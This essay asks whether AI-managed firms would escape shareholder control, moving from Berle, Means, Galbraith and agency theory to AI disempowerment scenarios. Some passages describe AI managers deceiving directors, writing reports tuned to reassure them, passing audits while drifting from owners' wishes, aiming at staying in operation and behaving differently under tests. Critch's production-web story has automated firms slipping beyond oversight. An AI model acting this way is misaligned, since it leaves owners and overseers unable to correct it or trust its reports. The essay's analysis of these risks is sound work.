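# Whether AI-managed corporations would escape shareholder and market control

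## How shareholders lost and regained control of large corporations

A corporation is a legal body that owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. Investors provide its capital in return for shares, but in a large corporation they almost never run the business; salaried managers do. Economists and lawyers have argued for about a century over whether those managers actually answer to the shareholders. AI systems that can do a manager's work raise the further question of whether the checks that tie human managers to shareholders' interests would still work on an AI-managed firm. In such a firm, AI systems make most decisions on strategy, spending and operations, whatever titles humans keep. Most of the existing checks took their present shape in the United States between the late 1970s and the late 1990s. For decades before that, shareholders of the largest companies had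 very little say.

### What a shareholder owns

A share gives its owner a vote, a claim on money and a right to sell. Shareholders elect the board of directors and vote on a few large matters such as mergers. Their claim on money is residual, which means it comes after everyone else's. Suppose a company takes in $100 million in a year and pays $75 million to workers and suppliers, $10 million in interest to lenders and $5 million in tax. The remaining $10 million belongs to the shareholders in the sense that nobody else has a claim on it, but they cannot collect it themselves. The board decides how much to pay out as dividends and how much to keep as retained earnings. A shareholder who dislikes the decision can sell to any willing buyer without asking the company.

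The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets executives' pay and approves the largest investments. Shareholders generally cannot order the company to build or close a plant. They can elect different directors, but this is difficult. The management scholar Jerry Davis points out in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?* (2026) that the sitting board nominates the candidates, who almost always run unopposed. Proposals from American shareholders are also generally only advisory.

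### Scattered owners

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that shareholders no longer controlled the largest American companies, despite their legal rights. Shareholdings had become so scattered that managers were in control.

Shareholders lost control largely because small investors had little financial reason to fight for it. If an investor with a thousandth of a company's shares spends $1 million on a campaign to replace bad managers, and this raises the company's value by $100 million, the investor gets back only $100,000. The other shareholders get the rest without paying anything. A sensible small shareholder therefore ignores the ballot, or signs a proxy (a form that lets somebody else cast the vote) and returns it to the management. Berle and Means contrasted shareholders with the owner of a horse,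 who has to feed it and can decide where it goes. Shareholders have no such duty or power over the company. Berle and Means also asked why the people in control would run the company for anyone else if they wanted profit for themselves.

Shareholders sometimes won. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. removed Robert Stewart, the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, after it came out that he had helped set up a shell company that sold oil to Standard at a markup. Rockefeller's side won the votes of about 5.5 million of the 8.5 million shares represented. But the family already held 14.9% of the votes, spent heavily and had the help of a national scandal. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1967), who retold the case in *The New Industrial State*, thought Rockefeller would have had little hope without the scandal and the money. Galbraith also cited a pre-war study of the 176 largest corporations,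 in which fewer than a third had any shareholder interest big enough even for potential control.

### Galbraith's technostructure

Berle and Means had explained why shareholders could not easily remove managers. Galbraith argued that the top managers were not really in charge either.

He began with the rule that power in production goes to whoever supplies the factor that is hardest to obtain or replace. In a farming economy that factor was land, since a landowner could easily find labour and the little capital that farming needed. Railways and steel made capital the scarce factor. By the middle of the twentieth century, large corporations were generating most of their own savings, but they struggled to assemble expertise and organize it to produce decisions.

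Making a car takes organized expertise because it draws on metallurgy, chemistry, engineering, procurement, styling and marketing, and nobody knows all of them well. Long lead times also require people who can forecast demand and secure materials years ahead. Galbraith's favourite illustration was an imaginary toaster that prints messages on the toast. The president of General Electric might think of it, but engineers would determine whether it could work and at what cost, and market researchers whether anyone would buy it. Nobody at the top would overrule them if their findings were unfavourable, so senior people ratify a decision that the staff have in effect already made.

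Galbraith's argument depends mainly on how hard it is for a superior to overrule a group of specialists. A superior can reverse one person's decision by judging the same facts better. If a decision combined the knowledge of twenty specialists, the superior cannot safely reverse it without consulting other specialists, so the power stays with specialists. When Galbraith ran American price controls early in the Second World War, he had formal authority over every price in the country but found he could change very little of what his lawyers, economists and accountants had worked out. He made the same point about the Manhattan Project. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, could have been replaced at any moment without loss, whereas the physicist Enrico Fermi and a few colleagues could have ended the work at certain stages.

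Galbraith used the term "technostructure" for everyone who brings specialized knowledge to corporate decisions, from the senior officers down to the edge of the routine workforce. Outsiders who intervene know less than this group and spoil its decisions, so the technostructure needs autonomy, which depends on a secure minimum of earnings. A loss brings questions from bankers and angry shareholders, while profit above the comfortable level mostly goes to other people. The technostructure therefore puts avoiding losses ahead of maximizing profit. The largest firms were good at avoiding losses. In all but two of the years from 1954 to 1976, fewer than five of the top hundred industrial companies made one.

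Once earnings are safe, the technostructure can choose its goals, and Galbraith had little doubt that it chose the fastest possible growth in sales. Growth creates senior posts, promotions and higher pay for the people who make the decisions. It also spares them the misery of dismissing one another, which Galbraith thought could justify even fairly unprofitable expansion. The technostructure's goals also included technical prestige, as long as it did not endanger minimum earnings, and a rising dividend, as long as it did not slow growth.

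His evidence for the last part was weaker than for the rest. He cited a comparison by Monsen, Chiu and Cooley of large firms from 1952 to 1963, in which manager-controlled companies earned consistently lower returns on invested capital than companies with a substantial owner. Managers' preference for growth could explain the lower returns, but their idleness or bad judgment could explain them about as well.

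Critics at the time questioned whether the technostructure really held power and whether pursuing growth differed from pursuing profit. Robert Heilbroner, reviewing Galbraith's book for The New York Review of Books in 1967, thought that the technostructure might propose decisions but that directors or a few top officers still made them. He added that growth is hard to distinguish from profit-seeking over a long enough horizon. Galbraith's answer was that, over any given horizon, the prices and spending that maximize growth differ from those that maximize profit. In 1973, a Marxist reviewer in the same publication took the objection about power further, arguing that real power lies with whoever can hire and fire, and that top managers, being rich shareholders themselves, use it as capitalists would.

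However, the power to fire people gives shareholders control only to the extent that those people can be replaced. Groves and Fermi could both formally be dismissed, but only one of them was easy to replace. Much of the disagreement between Galbraith and these critics depends on how replaceable the experts were, and the same question applies to AI managers.

### Agency cost

By the mid-1970s economists had found a cooler way to describe the problem. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, both then at the University of Rochester, start from any contract in which one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service and hands over some decisions along the way. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what the principal would want. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define agency cost as a sum:

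agency cost = monitoring spending by the principal + bonding spending by the agent + residual loss

Monitoring covers audits, budget limits and pay schemes. Bonding is what agents spend to guarantee that they will behave well, or pay compensation if they don't. The residual loss is the value shareholders still lose despite both. If shareholders spend $3 million a year monitoring a manager, the manager spends $1 million on guarantees, and the manager's remaining bad decisions cost shareholders $6 million, the agency cost is $10 million.

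The smaller a manager's stake in a company, the less the manager loses by wasting its money. A manager who owns the whole company and spends $100,000 of its money on a pointless trip loses $100,000. With 5% of the shares, the manager loses $5,000 and the other shareholders lose $95,000. Jensen and Meckling argued that outside shareholders can still be acting sensibly, because perfect control would itself cost money, and a firm that falls short of its maximum value can still be the best arrangement available. Galbraith had asked who holds power in the corporation, while Jensen and Meckling asked how much value its owners lose. On their account, a firm can be badly run without being out of control.

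They also warned against treating a firm as a person with intentions. They described it as a legal fiction that ties together contracts among people with different aims, and its behaviour as an outcome, rather like a market price. The warning also applies to AI-managed firms. One can ask whether such a firm would escape its owners without asking whether it, or its software, wants to.

### How owners regained influence

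Before 1980, executives held only modest amounts of their companies' stock and options, according to Chicago Booth's *The Evolution of U.S. Corporate Governance*. Boards tended to be friendly with management. Proxy fights, in which rival candidates compete for shareholders' votes, were rare and usually failed. Several things then changed within about fifteen years.

A buyer who thinks a company is badly run can offer its shareholders more than the market price, buy a majority of the shares, replace the managers and profit from the improvement. Economists call this the market for corporate control. Mitchell and Mulherin found that in the 1980s nearly half of all major American companies received a takeover offer, and incumbent managers contested between 20% and 40% of tender offers (public bids made directly to shareholders).

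Galbraith thought retained earnings protected the technostructure because no banker can attach conditions to them. In a leveraged buyout, investors borrow to buy all of a company's shares, often until debt exceeds 80% of its capital. The interest then absorbs the company's free cash flow, the cash left after funding every project worth more than it costs, which managers could otherwise have retained. From 1984 to 1990, American corporations retired over $500 billion more equity than they issued. About a third of the buyouts completed after 1985 later defaulted, though often because the buyer had paid too much. Campeau paid $7.67 billion for Federated Department Stores, whose debt and equity had been trading at $4.25 billion. Federated went on to yield about $5.85 billion, which was more than its earlier market value but so far below the purchase price that the deal was ruinous for Campeau.

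If managers stray from shareholders' interests because they own too little of the firm, one remedy is to give them a larger stake. Hall and Liebman calculated that shares and options rose from under 20% of chief executives' pay in 1980 to almost half in 1994. In buyouts, the chief executive's average stake rose from 1.4% to 6.4%.

Pension funds, mutual funds and other large institutions owned under 30% of the American stock market in 1980 and over 50% in 1996, by Gompers and Metrick's count. A fund with 5% of a company gets fifty times as much of any gain in its value as an investor with 0.1%, so voting is more likely to be worth its effort. In 1992 the securities regulator dropped a rule that had required a shareholder to file a detailed statement before talking to more than ten others. Even so, a review of twenty studies of shareholder activism found slight effects on company value at best.

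Directors began to receive more of their pay in shares, and boards shrank somewhat and became more willing to dismiss chief executives. A study of large companies from 1971 to 1994 found that chief executives were forced out most often in the last six years of that period.

Under competition, a firm that wastes money should lose customers to one that does not, and eventually run out of funds. Galbraith discounted this check because he thought the largest firms controlled their markets. In 2017, a writer on the economics blog Digitopoly looked back at the dominant corporations of 1967 and concluded that they had much less control over their futures than Galbraith believed.

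Takeovers had become less hostile by the late 1990s. Managers contested 15% or fewer of tender offers in that decade, and many of them, now holding stock options, had come to share the shareholders' view. The finance professor Steven Kaplan summed up the change by saying "we are all Henry Kravis now", referring to the buyout investor.

How much the checks themselves contributed to this is less clear than the sequence of events suggests. Productivity grew fast in the 1960s, when shareholders were supposedly helpless. Family-controlled firms, whose owners could see what was going on, built sprawling conglomerates in those years just as manager-controlled firms did. Part of the explanation may be that deregulation and new technology required capital to leave old industries quickly, and financial markets are better than managers at moving it. If so, owners' influence might recede once the capital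 has moved. Galbraith's son James, also an economist, makes a different defence in The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic We Live In*. He grants that his father did not foresee financiers' counterattack in the 1980s, but he attributes the damage to extreme interest rates and thinks the firms that emerged in the 1990s were as much under the control of their technostructures as before.

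Some founders have avoided these checks by selling low-vote shares to the public and keeping high-vote shares for themselves. Davis reports that almost half of technology companies listing since 2020 have done this. At SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, only a majority vote of the Class B shares can remove Elon Musk, who owns most of them. Davis objects that well-designed pay does little good if a chief executive turns out to be inept and nobody can do anything about it.

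### Degrees of AI management and three tests of owner control

"AI management" covers arrangements that differ a great deal in how much they hand over.

When AI systems give *advice to executives*, they analyse an acquisition or draft a budget, and people decide. Under *delegated operations*, they set prices, place orders and schedule work on their own, within budgets and goals that people have chosen. Under *delegated top management*, they also choose the strategy and allocate capital, and the human officers mostly sign off on the decisions. Only a firm with delegated top management is fully AI-managed.

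It can be hard to tell whether an AI system advises a firm's managers or manages the firm itself because, as Galbraith argued, the people who ratify a decision are not always the ones who make it. A chief executive who approves four hundred AI recommendations a month, and could not evaluate any of them without asking another AI system, is formally taking advice but is probably not managing. A better test than job titles, which will not settle the question, is how often people overturn the AI system's choices and whether they have any independent grounds for doing so.

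Whether owners control such a firm comes down to three tests:

- *Replacement*: can they remove the management and install another?
- *Objective*: can they change what the management pursues, for instance from growth to profit?
- *Cash*: can they take money out of the firm when they would rather have it themselves?

A corporation has escaped its owners' control when they fail one or more of these tests in practice, even if their legal rights are intact. By Galbraith's account, the owners of large corporations in the 1960s failed all three while keeping all their legal rights. The investors behind a 1980s buyout passed all three. SpaceX is harder to classify because one owner passes the replacement test and all the others fail it. Control has moved from some shareholders to another, which is a different problem from a management that no shareholder can control.

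Passing the test is also a matter of degree. If a board had to shut the business for six months to replace its AI manager, it would fail in practice, even though it had the right to replace the manager.

### Where the analogy breaks

An AI-managed firm is much like Galbraith's corporation. Its decisions rest on knowledge that directors and shareholders lack, so they may approve decisions they cannot judge. Galbraith thought that only a similar group with similar knowledge could safely review such decisions, and in his wartime office a second group would have slowed the work and hurt morale. A second AI system might do the review cheaply, but it is unclear whether it would be independent enough of the system it checked.

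AI managers differ from Galbraith's technostructure mainly in their motives. Galbraith argued that the technostructure favoured growth because its members had salaries and careers, wanted promotion, and did not want to sack their colleagues. An AI system has no salary or career. If AI-managed firms did favour growth over profit, there would have to be another cause, perhaps how developers trained the model, the instructions it received, or which firms survive.

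The same gap weakens the remedies. Share options worked because executives like money, and the threat of a takeover worked because they wanted to keep their jobs. It is not obvious what would replace either for an AI manager. However, the executives who keep their titles would still have careers and salaries, as would the staff of the AI supplier, the company that trains, hosts and updates the model.

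## The view that AI-run firms would slip from their owners' control

People who expect AI-run firms to escape their owners think competition would push firms to hand over more decisions to AI than any owner could follow, and that owners would lose control as a side effect. Most of them do not assume that the software would want power, or the promotions and security that Galbraith's specialists wanted.

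### Why firms would delegate and owners could not keep up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing it. They argue that these institutions have served people tolerably well partly because the institutions needed people to function. People have explicit control through means such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicit control because a firm that needs workers has to keep them willing to work. AI systems that replace human labour and judgement would remove the implicit control and could weaken the explicit control as well.

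The economic part of the argument starts with each firm's choice of how much decision-making to hand to AI. On this view, AI systems become better and faster than people at allocating investment, running supply chains and responding to the market. A firm can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision is therefore slower and more expensive to run than one that does not.

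Suppose two wholesalers use the same AI system to buy stock. The first lets it place orders immediately, while the second requires a manager's approval, which takes a day. If a supplier offers a discount that lasts an hour, only the first wholesaler gets it. After a year of missed discounts, the second wholesaler's shareholders may well want to abolish the approval rule themselves. They would then be giving up a means of control because it cost them money, even though nobody had defied them.

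Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become "far too fast, large and complex" for people to oversee. Complexity is the most serious of these obstacles for an owner. Somebody can review fast decisions afterwards, and an auditor can sample them if there are too many to check. But when decisions interact in complex ways, a reviewer might understand each of a thousand decisions and still not see their combined effect, however long the review takes.

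Proponents of this view distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people grow richer but hold a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people can no longer reliably afford what they need. Relative disempowerment is hard to notice because of rising prosperity. Losing power in one area also makes losing it in another more likely. If AI-run activity produces most of a country's wealth, for example, its government has less reason to listen to citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needs.

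### Corporations that trade with each other

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) imagine idealistic people setting up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. Similar corporations later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply raw materials to the rest. If some combination of them could sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity would lose its leverage as a trading partner. No single person or company would have decided to build such an economy, so no one would be responsible for making it safe. They present this as a possibility that ought to be avoided, and explicitly decline to forecast it.

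They also briefly explain why firing someone works. In their example, a chief executive, Alice, delegates work to an employee, Bob. She has to understand what he can do, tell him what she wants and be able to stop him if he behaves erratically. She can cut off his access to the computers and the building, and she can dismiss him, after which the other employees will typically stop going along with his plans.

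A board that dismisses a human chief executive relies on hundreds of employees to stop taking that person's orders. In an AI-managed firm, most of those employees might be software agents, perhaps running on the same model as the manager. The board's resolution would have little effect until somebody changed the passwords, the bank mandates and the authority to sign contracts. Critch and Krueger warn that switching off a faulty system is a fine strategy for simple machines but may be politically impossible once the system runs something like food distribution. Owners of such a firm could be unable to replace its manager even if the off switch worked perfectly.

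Andrew Critch told this idea as a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Technology companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, including settling staff disputes, and some companies even automate the chief executive's job. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web. One company in the network develops software that can improve the management software, and within a few years nearly all the human workers have left on very generous retirement packages.

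Each company's aim is now, loosely, to maximize production. Nobody can read its actual objectives, which are encoded in a large network of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practice during the early boom. Goods are plentiful and cheap, so nobody can make a legal case that consumers are being harmed. The directors grow worried and overwhelmed, and they can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, too much depends on the companies for anyone to stop them. The companies go on to use up farmland, water and eventually the oxygen in the air, and humanity goes extinct.

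Critch later explained, in answer to questions about the story, how a competent board would get into this position. The directors find that regular check-ins with the AI chief executive make the company slow and uncompetitive, so they increasingly tell it to act without them. Imagine a building-materials company whose directors review every contract above $1 million that the AI manager proposes. They reject very few, but the review takes four days, and the company keeps losing bids to faster rivals. They raise the threshold to $10 million, later to $100 million, and finally ask only for a quarterly summary. Profit rises each time, so each step can look sensible. After five years, the directors have long since stopped looking closely at contracts, and customers' AI systems expect an answer within seconds. Going back to the first rule would now ruin the company. In Critch's account, every board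 wishes the others would stop, but none can stop alone and stay competitive, and an agreement with competitors could break competition law.

Critch tells the story three ways, all with the same ending. In one, companies automate managers first, and in another they automate engineers first. In the third, banks automate themselves to avoid being left behind, and countries with strict rules either relax them or see their economies fall behind. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where one person can wander off and the others will keep going until the straggler catches up. In the story, competition to produce keeps the process going in a similar way. Owners who restrained their AI manager would lose business to companies that had not, so restraining one company changes very little.

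However, such fierce competition would also protect shareholders in one way, because a company that cannot spare four days to review a contract cannot afford to waste money on prestige or needless expansion either. The story therefore shows owners losing control over how the company behaves more clearly than it shows them losing profits. Critch's story leaves out what happens to the dividends. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked him roughly this question, which leads to the opposite view, that AI managers would obey owners better than human executives do. All the companies together cause the disaster at the end, as with pollution. It would kill the shareholders too, but it could happen even if every company had followed its owners' instructions.

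### The argument in numbered steps

The AI literature and Galbraith's theory can be combined into a single argument about AI-managed firms:

1. Competition leads firms to hand strategy, spending and operations to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues state this, and so does Critch. In Galbraith's version, complex technology and long lead times forced firms to rely on specialists.
2. The AI systems then decide on the basis of knowledge that owners and directors cannot follow. The same authors state this too, and Critch and Krueger expect powerful AI systems to act too fast for people to oversee at all times. Galbraith's equivalent was the car that no single person knew how to make.
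3. Owners who cannot judge a decision cannot safely reverse it, so control passes to whoever has the knowledge. The AI authors describe the result, but this explanation of it comes from Galbraith.
4. Boards, auditors and takeover bidders need the same knowledge to check the management. Critch gives examples, with overwhelmed directors and government auditors who learn little. The analogy with the technostructure supplies the general rule.
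5. A firm that nobody corrects will pursue growth. Critch states this as maximizing production. Galbraith derived it from managers' careers. For AI-managed firms, one candidate cause is that the firms that reinvest the most end up holding most of the capital.
6. Therefore owners can keep all their legal rights and still fail at least one of the three tests of control. This conclusion comes from the analogy. The AI authors are mainly concerned with people in general, not shareholders.

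The first step, that firms would delegate management to AI, is the easiest to accept. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, sometimes without stating it. That assumption matters for predictions about the whole economy, but for a firm to delegate, AI systems only have to manage well and cheaply enough to give it an advantage. If progress stopped at that point, that would not bring the human managers back.

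Step 3 is much weaker for AI than it was for engineers. Those specialists had power because they were hard to replace, whereas a company that distrusts its AI manager can rent another model the same afternoon. General competence would therefore give the AI manager no hold over the owners, but knowledge of the particular business might. An AI manager might, for example, have spent three years bargaining with 2,000 suppliers and learned which of them will accept late payment and which are close to bankruptcy. If the company keeps that information in records that another model can read, a successor can take over quickly, but if only the first system or its vendor can use the information, the company is as dependent on them as General Groves was on Fermi.

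Step 4 also requires that owners be unable to judge an AI manager's results, not just its decisions, or their checks would still work. Shareholders have never understood technical subjects such as metallurgy, but buyout investors in the 1980s could still see when a company was earning less than its assets should allow, and they acted on that. Owners might lose this ability if the AI manager also prepared the reports they used to judge it. Critch and Krueger note that if developers reward an AI system for explanations that convince people, they are in effect training it to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake. If developers had tuned a manager's reports to reassure directors, those reports would be poor evidence of its performance.

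Money in the bank is harder to misrepresent, so the cash test depends less on specialist knowledge than the other two, but directors still need some. If an AI manager earns $900 million and proposes to invest $850 million of it, the board can insist on a $500 million dividend without understanding any of the projects. But the directors cannot tell whether they have stopped $450 million of waste or turned down the company's best investments. After guessing wrong once or twice, they may accept the manager's figure.

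The conclusion does not depend on Step 5. An AI manager that nobody could replace or redirect would have escaped control even if it paid large dividends for decades. Growth would make the escape expensive for owners, because the firm would keep money they would rather receive.

### Two different losses of control

Writers on this subject often conflate the claim that shareholders would lose control of firms with the claim that humanity would lose control of the economy. The first can be true without the second. If Galbraith was right about the 1960s, shareholders had lost control of the largest American companies, but they had lost it to other people, who depended on millions of workers.

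The second can also be true without the first, at least if "humanity" means most people rather than everyone. A town of 1,000 people might produce $100 million a year, with $60 million going to wages, divided equally, and $40 million to profits. A hundred residents own 80% of the shares, and the other 900 own the rest. The 900 receive $54 million in wages and $8 million in profits, or 62% of the total. AI systems then take over all the work, and output triples to $300 million, all of it profit. The 900 now receive $60 million, almost as much as before, but their share has fallen to 20%. Nobody needs their labour, so they can no longer strike or threaten to leave, and those who own no shares receive nothing. Yet every firm has obeyed its shareholders throughout, and they could replace its AI manager, change the manager's objective and collect the cash.

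A critic of Kulveit and colleagues argues this case at length in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to capital, which people own. If they did earn wages, the ease of making more AI systems might drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Nor does the critic see why competition would make AI systems owners. A person can stay competitive by letting an AI system make as much money as possible without oversight, and then keep the money. The critic sees the main danger as economic power ending up with very few people. The critic guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

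This is a strong objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it is less reassuring for shareholders than it first appears. Berle and Means noticed in 1932 that owning an asset is different from collecting what it earns. The critic assumes that owners will collect those earnings once AI systems are aligned, and leaves open whom the systems are aligned with. The critic concedes that the original argument is more plausible if AI systems are mildly misaligned, honest enough not to seek power but not fully truthful or faithful to anyone's interests. But the critic doubts that this would last, since people would set millions of AI systems to work on the problem, and those systems would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

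A few months after the original paper, Kulveit answered a related objection in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025). He supposes that everyone has a personal AI system that faithfully represents them. He thinks this would help somewhat but not enough, because corporations and states also pursue goals and would have their own AI systems. A corporation can make its systems share information and follow one strategy, but the systems of a million individuals have a million different goals and have to negotiate.

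This is only partly discouraging for scattered shareholders. Studying a company used to cost them more than a small holding could repay, but a personal AI system could read the accounts and vote for almost nothing, and might even find other dissatisfied shareholders. Kulveit's argument also treats the corporation as something with aims of its own, which Jensen and Meckling warned against. The argument applies to owners only if somebody sets up the AI manager to serve the company as an institution, protecting its market share and survival, instead of serving the people who own it. A board might easily do that without noticing, for instance by telling the system to act "in the long-term interests of the company".

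David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that ordinary competition would set off a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with its user. He said people would go from being essential producers to "meddlesome parasites" in a machine-run economy. The phrase describes workers better than shareholders, but it applies in much the same sense to an owner who insists on approving contracts.

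*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of checking AI systems' work. In the model, a given amount of human oversight can keep only so much AI activity aligned. Past that limit, alignment decays unless institutions find ways to steer more of the activity. Because firms and individuals keep the gains from automation while other people bear the worst risks, the market can drift into a "Hollow Economy", with enormous measured activity and very little human control. Shareholders could do very well out of such an economy for a long time, so the model gives more support to the claim that humanity would lose control than to the claim that owners would.

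Owners' self-interest may not be enough to keep AI-run firms under their control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form called the A-corp for businesses that AI systems run, addresses the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies partly that AI will become a large part of the economy in any case, and that governments could redistribute income to people who lose their jobs. It also argues that a human owner will not be inclined to let an AI system spend the company's assets on its own goals. Owners surely would not want that, but shareholders in the 1960s did not want managers to spend their money on growth either, and for about twenty years they could do very little to stop it.

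## The view that AI managers would obey owners better than human executives do

If an AI manager has no interests of its own, owners might get more obedience from it than from human executives, while relying much less on takeovers, share options and board oversight. Legal scholars were making versions of this prediction before AI systems could run a business. Enriques and Zetzsche (2020) collected such predictions in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* to dispute them. Some of the scholars they cite expect algorithms to make better governance decisions on average than people, because algorithms process more information and have no biases or "side interests". Others expect shareholders to monitor companies directly, which would make boards unnecessary.

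### Six differences from a human executive

An AI manager has no private fortune or career to protect, so shareholders would save the money that executives spend on comfort and needless expansion, and the bonuses they now pay to discourage such spending. Concern for their careers can also make executives too cautious. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has an even chance of returning $300 million or nothing. An investor with shares in a hundred companies would want all of them to take such bets, which earn $50 million on average, but a chief executive who could lose the job over a failure may well refuse. Shareholders would get these benefits only if training had not given the AI manager some other aim, such as staying in operation or pleasing whoever grades its work.

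Boards can also test an AI manager before appointing it. They could run it through a thousand simulated years of business, with chances to hide a loss or overpay for a competitor, whereas they choose a human chief executive from interviews, references and a record at other firms that may owe much to luck. Such testing would spare shareholders much of the cost of appointing an unsuitable manager and finding out years later. But the tests predict behaviour in office only if the system cannot distinguish them from real business, or behaves the same way when it can. Tests that replay real history have a further weakness, because a model trained on old business news may have learned which acquisitions failed.

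Complete records would make misconduct harder to hide. The American bank Wells Fargo admitted to opening about 3.5 million accounts without customers' knowledge, which inflated its earnings and share price. This had cost the bank more than $4.5 billion by the time Enriques and Zetzsche wrote, and they point out that the signs of fraud were visible only in daily operations. An AI manager could log every instruction, forecast and rejected alternative, and auditors could use other AI systems to read the whole log, so monitoring would cost less and catch more misconduct. This would work only if the log showed the real reasons for decisions and someone independent could interpret it.

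Ordinary shareholders might never see such a log. David Yermack, a professor at New York University, has imagined companies posting their transactions on a shared ledger, so that anyone could compile their accounts at any time. Enriques and Zetzsche answer that companies have good commercial reasons for secrecy. Apple, for example, would not publish sales figures for its watch because the figures could help competitors.

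Owners could rewrite an AI manager's objective, whereas they have to give a human executive an incentive to change course. If shareholders want a company to stop expanding and pay out cash, but the chief executive's bonus depends on sales, the board has to negotiate a new contract and hope that old habits change too. If the manager were an AI, the board might only have to edit a paragraph of instructions, which could take an afternoon. Shareholders would save the cost of the new incentive and whatever they lose while the old one is still in effect. This assumes that the written instructions govern the system's behaviour and that the board has the power to edit them.

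An AI manager could also be easier to replace. When a chief executive leaves, the company may have to pay $30 million in severance and may lose several senior staff and the trust of its largest customers. Boards therefore keep mediocre executives longer than they otherwise would, which is a mild form of entrenchment. An AI manager needs no severance, and its successor could work alongside it for a month, making trial decisions on the same questions, before the board switched over. This assumes that a competing model is available and can use the company's records.

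Finally, identical copies of one AI system could replace layers of middle managers. If each of four layers passes on 90% of what the layer above intended, only about 66% reaches the people doing the work. Middle managers also have their own careers to protect. Copies would have the same instructions and could read the same records. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, expect that even AI that only assists people will reduce many of the agency and coordination costs inside firms, though they also expect oversight at the top to become harder. The gain depends on the copies keeping to the company's objective in different jobs and not all making the same mistake. Replacing middle managers could also remove a safeguard, because they sometimes refuse an improper order or warn the board about it, and copies of the system that gave the order probably would not.

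### Christiano's reply to Critch

These advantages matter for Critch's story of the production web, which Paul Christiano said did not explain how the automated companies stop serving their shareholders. If every AI system in a company wanted to benefit the shareholders, the company would still automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition forces most of that behaviour, but it doesn't determine who receives the proceeds. Christiano asked why such a company would ever become unable to hand its resources to its owners, and why its AI chief executive would not simply tell the directors where things were heading.

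Critch answered that the board itself had told the AI chief executive to stop checking in. Christiano still considered such a system misaligned, because it keeps the directors happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want. He called this a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. If people can keep their property only by checking on a system every day, he argued, the system is not aligned with them. He argued that an aligned manager could work at full speed without supervision and without its owners losing anything.

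Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so treating a nearly aligned system as fully aligned is unsafe. Whether this arithmetic applies to a company depends on how its errors combine. An AI manager that overpays one invoice in ten thousand costs its owners very little, however many invoices it handles. But errors compound if each small departure becomes the starting point for the next, as when a board keeps raising the threshold for reviewing contracts.

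They also disagreed about whether owners could afford to take money out. Critch expected organizations that only accumulate resources to outcompete those that spend some on things people value. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if people save 99% of their income on average and one owner saves only 95%, the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a smaller loss, of about a third. On either figure, modest dividends would reduce owners' influence only very gradually, and the owner would still end up thousands of times richer.

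Christiano argued that owners keep control if their AI systems are aligned with them, but he did not assume that the market would supply such systems. He expected that, for many purposes, people would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appear to do a good job, please the board and pass the best audits that people can follow. A company could therefore buy one in good faith and believe for years that it had an obedient manager.

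### When owners can compute decisions

In Christiano's account, owners still delegate to a manager, though a more faithful one. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, suggests that owners might need to delegate less. Owners give managers discretion because nobody can write instructions for every situation. A manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price will miss a bargain when the market falls. One ordered to buy at the lowest price might choose a supplier that delivers poor materials or is in trouble with its workers or regulators. But once a machine can compute the relevant factors, owners can have it continuously work out the best decision, and the company can run on detailed rules.

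Fagan's main example is an email newsletter run by software that collects articles from the web, arranges them by topic, sends them to subscribers and takes payment. The software can also adjust the selection to readers' tastes. Owners could put routine activities like this into separate companies, with detailed instructions in the charter, by-laws or contracts. The legal duties of loyalty and care would then matter less, because they govern managers' use of discretion. The manager would be more like a trustee who looks after property than a director who decides what to do with it.

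This could remove a good deal of agency cost from routine work, since a manager with no discretion cannot abuse it. But Fagan notes that no corporation has eliminated managerial discretion, and that machines cannot compute everything a company might face as long as some changes are unforeseeable. AI agents are also useful largely because they don't need detailed rules. Fagan describes agents that, when told to plan a birthday party, can choose the theme, guest list and presents on their own. An owner who hires such an agent to run a company is again delegating discretion, and the agent may not make the choices the owner would want.

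Even where rules are enough, following them is not quite the same as obeying an owner. Fagan observes that if the record of who owned the newsletter disappeared, the software would keep publishing it and handling the payments.

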